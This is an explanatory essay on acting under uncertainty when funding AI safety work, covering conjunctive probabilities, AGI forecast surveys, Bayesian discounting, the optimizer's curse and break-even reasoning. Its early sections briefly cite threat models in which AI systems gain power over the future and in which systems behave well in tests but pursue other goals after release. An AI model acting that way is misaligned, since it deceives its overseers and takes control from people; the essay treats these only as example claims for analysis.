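# Acting when confident beliefs are vague and specific beliefs are speculative

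## Why the surest beliefs are often too vague to act on

Decision theory is the study of how people should choose when they are uncertain about the outcomes. Its standard advice is to list the options, judge how likely the possible outcomes are, and pick the option with the best average result. This requires beliefs detailed enough to tell the options apart, and people seldom hold such beliefs with much confidence on large, unfamiliar problems. For example, a charitable foundation may be almost certain that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will matter a great deal this century, but have only a guess about which danger deserves its money, when that danger will arrive, or whether a given project would reduce it.

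The same difficulty arises in medicine, climate planning and defence. A doctor can be sure that a patient is ill without knowing which drug to prescribe. In such cases, beliefs that are more likely to be true tend to offer less action-guidance, meaning they do less to narrow down which option to choose.

### General and specific arguments for working on AI

Arguments for working on the long-term effects of AI vary widely in detail. A general argument might have only two steps: AI powerful enough to transform society could plausibly arrive this century, and if it does, influencing its development is probably among the best ways to improve the long-term future. A specific argument also explains what goes wrong. The most detailed arguments include a complete threat model, which is a step-by-step description of how AI leads to catastrophe.

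AI Impacts, a research group on the long-run effects of AI, has collected ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. The most general, called "large impacts", is that AI will affect society enormously, and enormous effects raise the chance of enormous harm. The group lists the objection that electricity production also has enormous effects, yet nobody treats power companies as a threat to human survival. A much more specific argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and will make them competent enough to gain power, so that AI systems end up controlling the future. Critics can dispute each step of this argument, for instance by doubting that greater competence beats every other source of power.

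People who recruit for AI safety disagree about whether to start with general or specific arguments. Those who favour general arguments point out that they are more likely to be right. Experts disagree widely about which catastrophes are plausible, and sceptics sometimes cite that disagreement to dismiss the whole subject, although it weakens only the arguments that depend on one particular catastrophe. Those who favour specific arguments answer that general ones offer almost no help in finding a remedy. For example, people who know that greenhouse gases are warming the planet can cut emissions, remove the gases from the air or look for ways to cool the Earth. They would have little idea what to do if they knew only that human activity was disturbing the climate.

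A recruiter who mixes the two kinds of argument can also mislead. Suppose an AI safety researcher persuades a newcomer that AI will probably transform the world within a century, and the newcomer starts to worry about discriminatory software and autonomous weapons. The researcher then assigns the newcomer to a project on training AI systems from human feedback, to keep the systems from pursuing unintended goals. This is a bait and switch, because nothing the newcomer accepted is a reason to prefer that project to a campaign against military AI.

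Defenders of the general argument can reasonably reply that it only explains why someone should care, and that the newcomer needs a separate inquiry into what might go wrong before deciding what to do. General arguments can motivate that inquiry, much as the observation that the planet was warming gave scientists a reason to look for the cause. They can also justify a broad mix of projects, but not a grant that would help in only one scenario. A funder who skips the inquiry has no better grounds for such a grant than the newcomer had.

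### Why detail lowers probability

The trade-off follows from a basic rule of probability. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last factor can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at most P(A). Requiring B as well can rule out situations in which A is true, but it can't add any. The table applies this rule to four claims about AI, using illustrative probabilities.

| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | Probability that all claims so far are true | Work it would favour |
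|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will have very large effects on society this century | 0.9 | 0.9 | Paying attention to AI |
| Those effects include a serious danger of permanent catastrophe | 0.6 | 0.54 | Safety work of some kind |
| The main danger is AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend | 0.5 | 0.27 | Technical research on AI systems' goals |
| Those systems will behave well in tests and pursue other goals after release | 0.5 | 0.135 | Tests that expose concealed goals |

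A funder can be 90% sure of the claim in the top row, but it doesn't favour any project over another. By the bottom row, the funder knows what to pay for, but the story that justifies the spending is more likely to be false than true. A month-by-month scenario such as AI 2027 combines many more than four conditions, so its probability is far lower still.

The figure of 0.135 is the probability of only one route to catastrophe. If researchers showed that the full four-part story was false, the probability that the top two claims are both true would fall only from 0.54 to about 0.47, which is (0.54 − 0.135) ÷ (1 − 0.135), because most of the 0.54 came from other ways for things to go wrong. The multiplication also requires each probability to be conditional on the earlier claims being true. Someone who doubts that AI will amount to much may, for that reason, also doubt that it will pursue unintended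 goals, and counting the same doubt at every row makes almost any detailed story look absurd.

### Older statements of the trade-off

The philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of rational belief on this tension, starting with his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*. An inquirer, as Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, describes the position, has two aims: to avoid error and to gain valuable information. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would always choose the weakest possible answer, the one that adds nothing to what they already believe. Levi therefore scores each possible answer A by

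Q(A) − q × M(A).

Here Q(A) is the probability that A is true. M(A) ranges from 0 to 1 and is lower when A carries more valuable information, so an answer that rules nothing out has an M of 1. The number q, also between 0 and 1, sets how much risk of error the inquirer will accept to gain information.

In *Potential Answers*, Olsson (2006) describes a chemist who wants to predict whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue, and who gives red a probability of 0.9 and white 0.09. Each colour has an M of 1/3. A chemist with q at 0.3 should accept "red", which scores 0.80 against 0.79 for "red or white". One with q at 0.2 should accept only "red or white", which scores roughly 0.86 against 0.83 for "red". The answer changes at q = 0.27. The two chemists have the same evidence and probabilities, and differ only in q, which is how much they will risk for a definite answer.

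Levi uses his score to decide what to accept as true, but leaves practical choices to probabilities and expected values. Someone funding an experiment wants detail for practical reasons, so the extra precision of "red" is worth nothing to them if knowing the colour would not change what anyone does next.

Psychologists have found that ordinary people also trade accuracy against informativeness. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference, and a model that adds up accuracy and informativeness fitted the rankings. In one question, described in Yaniv and Foster (1997), *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, participants saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. Ninety per cent preferred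 "140–150", although only the wide range contained the true number. This is a little less strange given that the midpoint of the narrow range was slightly closer to 159 (off by 14, against 16).

The 1997 paper examined the people who produce estimates rather than those who receive them. In one study, 44 University of Chicago students answered 42 general-knowledge questions and chose how coarse each answer would be, such as a century, a decade or a single year. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. In another study, 43 people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure contained the answer. These ranges contained it only 43% of the time and were not significantly wider than the freely chosen ones. The median participant would have had to widen them 17-fold to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster attribute this to people using the width of a range to signal how large an error to expect,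 rather than to mark a near-certain boundary.

The participants were mostly students answering trivia questions, so the numbers do not carry over to expert forecasts of AI. The motive to be useful plausibly does, because advisers have it too. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, suggest that a cooperative witness gives the most precise answer that still passes some threshold of confidence. This strategy fails when the witness knows very little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that for poorly known facts, there may be no answer that is both informative enough and held with enough confidence. People then often gave answers they were not confident in, even though they were free to answer as coarsely as they liked. The option to answer "don't know" gave them an alternative. A funder who presses an expert for a date or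 a probability, and makes "don't know" an awkward reply, can expect more precision than the expert's knowledge supports.

### The two-grant example

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. The first is an evaluation team that would test AI systems for many kinds of dangerous behaviour and produce 30 units of benefit in any case. The second is a programme to defend against one specific threat, which would produce 100 units if the threat is real and nothing if it is not.

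| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | 30 | 30 |
| Targeted programme | 100 | 0 |

The funder's best guess is that the threat has a 40% chance of being real. Philosophers call the probability a person gives to a claim a credence. An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the targeted programme, that is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, compared with 30 for the evaluation team.

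If the 40% were as reliable as the odds on a roulette wheel, the funder would face what decision theorists call risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known but the result is not. (In phrases such as "AI risk", the word means a danger.) Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) adds that they may not even know which actions will be open to them. The two-grant example is simpler because it treats the benefits as settled and only the probability as uncertain.

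The funder's evidence does not single out 40%, so a range of probabilities represents it more honestly. The funder has moderate confidence that the right probability lies between 20 and 60%, and high confidence that it lies between 5 and 80%. Philosophers have worked out decision rules for sets of probabilities ranked by confidence in this way. Here too, greater confidence comes with less detail. The expected value of the targeted programme runs from 20 to 60 units over the narrower range and from 5 to 80 over the wider one. Both include values above and below the evaluation team's 30, so neither settles the choice.

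The funder can also compare the grants without probabilities by looking at regret, which is the gap between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded. Choosing the evaluation team leads to a regret of 70 if the threat is real, and choosing the targeted programme leads to a regret of 30 if it is not.

### Three things that can be robust

People who distrust precise forecasts often look for something "robust", but they can mean quite different things by it. An argument is robust to the extent that its conclusion survives if some premises, models or definitions turn out wrong. The general case for caring about AI is quite robust in this sense, since its conclusion doesn't depend on any single scenario. An option is robust to the extent that it gives an acceptable result across the futures or probabilities we cannot rule out. If 30 units is acceptable,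 the evaluation team is a robust option, whatever anyone thinks of the arguments about the threat.

A credence is robust when new evidence would hardly move it, and you can't tell from the number alone whether it is robust. Suppose Anna and Ben both give a 50% chance to heads on the next toss of a coin. Anna has watched the coin land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Ben has never seen it tossed and considers every possible bias equally likely. If the next ten tosses all land heads, Anna should raise her credence to about 50.5% and Ben should raise his to about 92%. The funder's 40% resembles Ben's 50% in that new evidence could move it a lot.

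Confusing a robust argument with a robust choice leads to bad grants. A robust case for worrying about AI doesn't make a particular programme a robust choice, because the programme may depend on details that the case leaves out. The reverse inference also fails, since a funder can have an excellent, safe option even when the argument about the threat is very shaky.

### When vagueness costs nothing and detail gains nothing

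Adding a condition to a claim never raises its probability, but whether it makes the claim more useful depends on the choice at hand. A vague belief is enough to act on whenever one option is best throughout its range. In the two-grant example, suppose the funder could say only that the threat has a 45 to 90% chance of being real. That range is wider than 20 to 60%, but the targeted programme's expected value exceeds 30 units throughout it, so the targeted programme is the better choice. A much narrower estimate of 25 to 35% would leave the choice open.

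Planners can sometimes frame a decision so that a broad judgement is specific enough to act on. Helgeson describes a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply the Boston area, in which Brown and colleagues asked whether the existing system would cope with a changing climate. They required the system to meet demand in full with 95% reliability, then identified the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which it would fail to do so. This divided all the possible climates into two groups, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the region was to end up in each group, which they can do more credibly than forecast each variable. The drawbacks are that "Too Dry" groups mild shortages with severe ones, and that a dividing line based on the existing reservoirs may be less suitable for assessing alternatives to them.

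More detail doesn't always help either. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern point out that an answer is informative only to the extent that it rules out other answers to the question someone asked. To a person who wants to know which of three candidates will win an election, "Joe will win, and he's bald" is more specific than "Joe will win" but no more informative. The same test applies to actions. Learning which company's system would pose the threat, and in which month, would not change the funder's comparison between the two grants if the benefits in the table and the probability that the threat is real stayed the same. The same information could be very useful to a regulator with the power to inspect that company.

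## Grading each claim and discounting weakly supported estimates

The first step in deciding how far to trust each of one's vague and detailed beliefs about a problem is to list the argument's claims from general to specific and grade each one separately. Otherwise, confidence in the general claims tends to spread to the specific ones.

A claim's grade depends on how many independent lines of evidence support it, whether the method behind it has a track record of predictions that people have been able to check, and how much the answer changes when the definitions change. For example, a claim that holds under one meaning of "human-level AI" but fails under another is weaker than it looks.

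Independence is easy to overestimate, because sources often share their mistakes. Suppose n estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together). Averaging them is then worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

fully independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. Ten forecasters who read the same papers and talk to the same people may add very little to what two strangers would have said.

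Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a longer checklist for decisions about deploying advanced AI, which they have so far tried on only two scenarios. Decision-makers would check whether an argument is logically coherent, rests on evidence and agrees with other sources, and whether its simplifications are true enough for the decision at hand. The check on simplifications is a useful addition to the three tests above, because a model can be wrong in many details and still be good enough to base a decision on.

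### RAND's grades for forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are a good test of the procedure. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The report grades six signals often cited in debates about when AGI will arrive.

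| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the computing power used to train AI | High | Capability needs computing power but doesn't follow from it automatically |
| Capital investment in AI | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Shift towards earlier forecasts | High | Definitions vary, and the people making forecasts are not a neutral sample |
| Continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between computing power, data and performance | Medium | New designs or training methods may break the pattern |
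| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and results depend heavily on the assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No consensus between disciplines, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread through the economy |

According to a note under their table, the grades measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. This distinction matters most for the shift towards earlier forecasts, which has a high grade because surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models have all moved in the same direction. You can therefore be confident that forecasts have changed, but the new ones could still be wrong.

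The grades for independence also seem too high given other parts of the same work. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones predicting the earliest dates, so their spending does not independently confirm their forecasts. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever it believes about dates. Forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Investment and the shift in forecasts therefore deserve a high grade for consistency and a middling one for independence.

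The low grade for specific dates is easier to defend. Nobody has a record of dating AGI correctly. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Individual forecasts also change. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and the same team's dates became slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

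### How wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence of how definitions affect forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"), and when machines could do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labor"). As a group, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

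These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later. One possible reason is that the survey first asked them when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind that a question about "every task" did not.

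Even specialists reviewing the effect of definitions can mix them up. Sarma and colleagues partly explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. This is a mistake, since the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. In another chapter, they define high-level machine intelligence more weakly, requiring only that machines match a typical human in most professions.

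The gap also appears in earlier surveys. The 2022 survey had medians of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. In an earlier survey of the same kind, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers put full automation 122 years away, again much later than high-level machine intelligence. Both medians moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 and 48 years, which supports the claim that expectations have shifted but doesn't establish by how much. For full automation, the year by which respondents gave a 10% chance was slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, although the 50% year was earlier.

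The form of a question can affect a forecast even when the definition stays the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which some AI researchers estimated how likely machine intelligence was within a fixed number of years, and others estimated how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. Someone with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both questions. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes in framing can move a forecast by 10 to 15 years.

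The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports more recent forecasts from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The question differed in almost every respect from the one in the earlier survey, so these dates do little to confirm that survey's 2047. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming this would happen before 2100.

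The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Ignoring it makes the forecast seem earlier than it is. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The expert panel's year for 75%, on the same assumption, was 2065, which gives an overall chance of about 60% by then. Interpolating between 40% and 60% puts an overall 50% chance in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

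People can also easily misreport questions about what a panel will agree on as questions about what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of the LEAP panel's first results after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected to how it described such a question.

The panel at least answers some questions that resolve quickly. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the evaluation group METR had found that the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success took human experts about 1.5 hours. The median expert on the panel expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May it had already reached 3.1 hours. One result can't establish a track record, but a long series of them would show whether the panel tends to underestimate the pace of progress. Even then, skill at forecasting the next few months may not carry over to an event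 decades away.

### Weighing an estimate against a prior

A funder can't tell from grades alone whether to prefer a well-supported project with modest benefits or a speculative one with huge benefits. To compare them, the funder can turn each grade into a discount on the project's estimated benefits. The usual method is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before seeing the estimate, ideally based on the results of similar projects.

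Suppose the prior has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of the values in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The new estimate is x, and its errors have a standard deviation of e. If both distributions are normal, the adjusted estimate is

(m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

The formula weights each number by one divided by its variance, which is the squared standard deviation. The result also equals m + w × (x − m), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²). The weight w is the fraction of the claimed advantage over the prior that remains after the discount.

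Suppose a funder's prior for the value of each project has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A speculative analysis estimates one project's value at 100, with a standard deviation of 50. The estimate's weight w is 1/2,501, so the adjusted value is about 1.04. A careful analysis of another project estimates its value at 5, with a standard deviation of 1. This estimate's weight is one half, so the adjusted value is 3. The funder should choose the second project, although the estimate for the first is 20 times as large.

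The grades help to set e. When two reasonable wordings of a question give answers decades apart, the standard deviation for a forecast date can't be only a few years. Disagreement between experts also understates it. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A standard deviation based only on the spread of the experts' best guesses would need to be multiplied by about 1.4 to include the missing half of the variance.

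The same calculation can change the choice in the two-grant example. The funder estimated that the targeted programme was worth 40 units, with moderate confidence in a range of 20 to 60, or a standard deviation of about 20. Suppose similar programmes the funder has studied had expected values averaging 20 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The weight on the new estimate is then 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 0.2, and the adjusted value is 20 + 0.2 × (40 − 20) = 24 units, which is less than the evaluation team's 30. If better research cut the estimate's standard deviation to 10, the adjusted value would be 30 and the two grants would tie.

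This discount is appropriate only if the funder's 40% came from an analysis of the threat that ignored how similar programmes had turned out. If the funder had already lowered its estimate to 40% to account for those programmes, discounting it again would count the same doubt twice.

### The optimizer's curse

When a funder compares many options, the one with the highest estimate is also likely to be overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Always choosing that option will therefore produce worse results than estimated, on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

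They illustrated it with three options that are all worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option and trusts its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average overestimate grows to 1.54.

The effect doesn't depend on the options being equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let H be the option with the highest estimate and B the one that is truly best. Then

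estimate of H − true value of H ≥ estimate of H − true value of B ≥ estimate of B − true value of B.

The left-hand inequality holds because B is worth at least as much as H, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than H. The estimate of B is right on average, so the final difference averages zero, and the overestimate of H must average zero or more.

Shared errors weaken the curse. If a funder's estimates for several AI projects all assume the same arrival date for AGI, a mistake about that date may raise or lower all of them together without favoring any one project. Correlated errors can therefore make a ranking of projects more reliable, even though they mean the forecasts provide less independent evidence.

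When all estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though it can be expected to do less good than estimated. When some estimates are much less certain than others, the ranking becomes misleading, because options with large errors are more likely to come out on top. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects whose true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. Half the projects were "grounded", with estimation errors that had a standard deviation of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with a standard deviation of 200. Choosing the highest estimate meant funding a speculative project 93% of the time, and this was the wrong choice in about 70% of the simulations. Choosing only among the grounded projects saved nearly twice as many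 lives.

Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by their adjusted values. In titotal's simulation, the formula keeps 80% of a grounded estimate and 20% of a speculative one, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, the simulated funder chose correctly between the top project of each type about 75% of the time, and the average overestimate disappeared. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a paper Gelman co-wrote used the same kind of analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

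The simulation assumed that speculative projects vary in true value no more than grounded ones do, which is the assumption that matters most for AI safety. If their true values were also four times as spread out, the formula would keep 80% of both kinds of estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that the curse may distort comparisons between AI safety research and giving cash to poor people, because the value of the research is so much less certain. A supporter of the research can reply that its true value also varies far more from project to project. The formula leads to opposite recommendations depending on who is right, and there is little data to settle the question.

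### Discounting charities' claims

The charity evaluator GiveWell brought this kind of reasoning to philanthropy. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the case for it in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), responding to donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and treated the product as a charity's expected value. Some argued on this basis that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, since even a tiny chance of success would outweigh everything else.

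Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for this with a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula gives the new restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97 stars and the old one 4.70.

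Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky used the formula for normal distributions instead. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error equally large, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Past a certain point, a bigger claim without better evidence makes the proposal less attractive. Karnofsky used this result to answer "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

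GiveWell reports in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* that it had found serious flaws in a leading source of estimates of how much good aid programmes do per dollar. It still discounts some estimates heavily. For example, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. GiveWell has no separate correction for the optimizer's curse, and believes that its scrutiny of each charity already reduces the problem. titotal is not fully convinced, because estimates for two equally scrutinised charities can still differ greatly in uncertainty.

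### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

A more drastic approach is to limit how much an uncertain argument can count, whatever it concludes. Karnofsky proposed this in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In sequence thinking, you use one model of the world, break the decision into questions, make your best guess at each and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you look at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. You then weigh each perspective's recommendation by its robustness, by which Karnofsky means how likely the perspective is to survive more information and better reasoning.

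His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the odds of eventual space colonisation. A sequence thinker calculates the lives saved per dollar for each, then discounts each estimate for doubts. The vaccination estimate falls by 50% for optimistic evidence and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation, leaving a quarter of the original. The space estimate falls by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in succession for various doubts, leaving one part in 8,000. Despite this apparent caution, the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the original vaccination estimate, which it could easily be if the calculation includes enough future lives.

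Cluster thinking prevents this by capping the weight of each uncertain perspective. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Suppose a speculative model favours the space charity by a factor of a million, while expert opinion favours the vaccination charity by a factor of 3, the record of similar charities by 4 and the quality of the organisation by 2. Multiplied together, these factors favour the space charity by more than 40,000 to 1. If the speculative model is capped at a factor of 10, the vaccination charity wins by 24 to 10. Karnofsky doesn't give a formula, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

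One argument for the cap is that a single mistake can badly distort a long calculation. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for being frozen after death in the hope of later revival, which relies on ten conditions, each with a probability of 50 to 80%. If one of them should have been given a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson left out a condition that unlikely, the conclusion no longer holds. Multiplying by a modest safety factor would not protect against an error of that size. Another argument is that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and do not let an outlier dominate. If one component differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the system's designers would look for a programming error.

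Karnofsky admits that the cap can produce strange results. It may give the same weight to "this charity seems better run" and "this charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". The outcome also depends on how you count perspectives, because someone who splits one doubt into three counts it three times. The independence test from the grading step helps prevent this. If experts dislike space research only because similar projects have failed, expert opinion and the record of similar projects should share a single cap.

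People disagree more fundamentally about whether weakly supported probabilities should count for less at all. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky objects to the view that once you have adjusted a probability for every doubt, you should act on it like any other. He thinks people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of their reasoning. A strict believer in expected value would answer that two fully adjusted probabilities of 50% justify the same bet, even if one comes from a thousand coin tosses and the other from ignorance. That is correct if the adjustments are complete. Karnofsky's case is strongest when people can't tell how much they have left out, which is common in arguments about the distant future.

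Karnofsky considers sequence thinking better for generating ideas and for discussion, because it exposes every assumption and lets an unusual consideration lead to a surprising conclusion. He suspects that the world has too little of it. He considers cluster thinking better for choosing among options that have already been identified. The two methods agree when a calculation is robust enough, because a robust perspective can determine the decision by itself.

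### When discounting goes wrong

The severe discounts above depend on the normal distribution, which treats extreme values as practically impossible. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a project worth 100 would be 99 standard deviations from the average, and no realistic evidence could make that value believable. A normal distribution may describe restaurants reasonably well, but the best charities or research projects could be many times better than typical ones. A prior that allows for this has a "heavy tail", meaning very large values are rare but not absurd.

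GiveWell notes that the same formula works on the logarithms of the values, which gives a heavier tail. Suppose the typical project is worth 1 and about two-thirds of projects are worth between one-third and 3. An analyst estimates that a new project is worth 100, with a two-thirds chance of being right to within a factor of 3. The prior and the estimate get equal weight on the logarithmic scale, so the median adjusted value is 10 and the mean is about 13.5. Under the normal prior, an estimate of 100 with a smaller error shrank to 1.04, so the choice of distribution changed the answer about thirteenfold.

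As titotal points out, the optimizer's curse is weaker when true values are heavy-tailed but stronger when errors are. An analyst who multiplies six guesses can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so a funder who accepts a heavy-tailed prior should ask whether the estimate's error is heavy-tailed too. Otherwise, with a fixed error on the logarithmic scale, a bigger claim always leads to a bigger adjusted value, which leaves the funder open to Pascal's mugging.

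The prior is also a guess. Karnofsky asks whether a deworming charity should be compared with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and notes that nobody has figures for any of these. BeerAdvocate had no formal reason to add ten average reviews rather than one or 100, and Karnofsky believed its rankings had changed dramatically when it reduced the number. Ben-Haim raises the same problem with Smith and Winkler's remedy, which requires probability distributions that the decision-maker may be unable to obtain. In the two-grant example, raising the prior mean from 20 to 28 units raises the targeted programme's adjusted value from 24 to 30.4, just above the evaluation team's.

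Leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the difficulty, though, because taking an estimate at face value is equivalent to using a prior with an unlimited spread, under which a project worth a billion units is no more surprising than one worth 10. Hardly anyone believes that. It is more honest to repeat the calculation with several defensible priors. If the same option comes out best each time, the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision. If the best option changes, the decision depends on a judgement about similar projects, and the funder can look for evidence on that instead of refining the original estimate.

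Discounting can also cause funders to overlook an idea that is true and important. New ideas tend to have little evidence and no obvious comparison group, so they receive the heaviest discounts. If funders then refuse to pay for research on them, the evidence never improves. The normal prior makes this worse because it reduces an estimate of 100 to 1.04 and implies that the true value has almost no chance of exceeding 10, so further study seems pointless. The logarithmic version leaves about an 8% chance that the project is worth more than 30, which might well justify an inexpensive investigation.

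Karnofsky's division of labour is a partial answer, in which a funder uses undiscounted estimates to decide which ideas to investigate further and discounted ones to decide where most of the money goes. His own career suggests that a discount need not be permanent. In 2011 he criticised donors who thought that reducing the risk of extinction must be the best cause because the stakes were so high. By 2016 he was writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy about AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had.

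## Deciding how precise and how certain a belief must be

A weakly supported estimate can be good enough to act on if the decision doesn't require much precision or certainty. The easiest way to check is to calculate the break-even probability, at which two options have the same expected value. In the two-grant example, the evaluation team is worth 30 units in any case and the targeted programme is worth 100 if the threat is real. Their expected values are equal when 100 × p = 30, so the break-even probability is 30%. The funder only needs to judge whether the threat's probability is above or below 30%, and doesn't have to choose between estimates of 40% and 55%, because the targeted programme has the higher expected value at both.

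### Using the break-even probability

The same calculation works for other pairs of options. Suppose option A is better by G units if a claim is true, and option B is better by C units if it is false. Then A has the higher expected value whenever the probability of the claim exceeds

C ÷ (C + G).

In the two-grant example, C is 30 and G is 70, the same numbers as the two regrets.

A vague belief settles the choice if its whole range lies on one side of the break-even probability. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) describes a £50 bet on a contestant in a drag competition. The odds are even, so the bet breaks even at a 50% chance of winning. The bettor's best guess is 42%, with medium confidence in a range of 30 to 50% and high confidence in a range of 20 to 60%. The medium-confidence range is enough to turn the bet down, because no probability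 in it makes the bet profitable on average. The high-confidence range doesn't settle the choice, because it includes probabilities above 50%, at which the bet would be profitable on average.

When a range includes the break-even probability, its width determines how much a wrong choice could lose. The targeted programme's expected value exceeds the evaluation team's by 100 × p − 30. If the funder is sure the probability is between 25 and 35%, picking the wrong grant loses at most 5 units on average, so the funder can reasonably pick either one and move on. If the range is 5 to 80%, wrongly picking the targeted programme could lose 25 units, and wrongly picking the evaluation team could lose 50.

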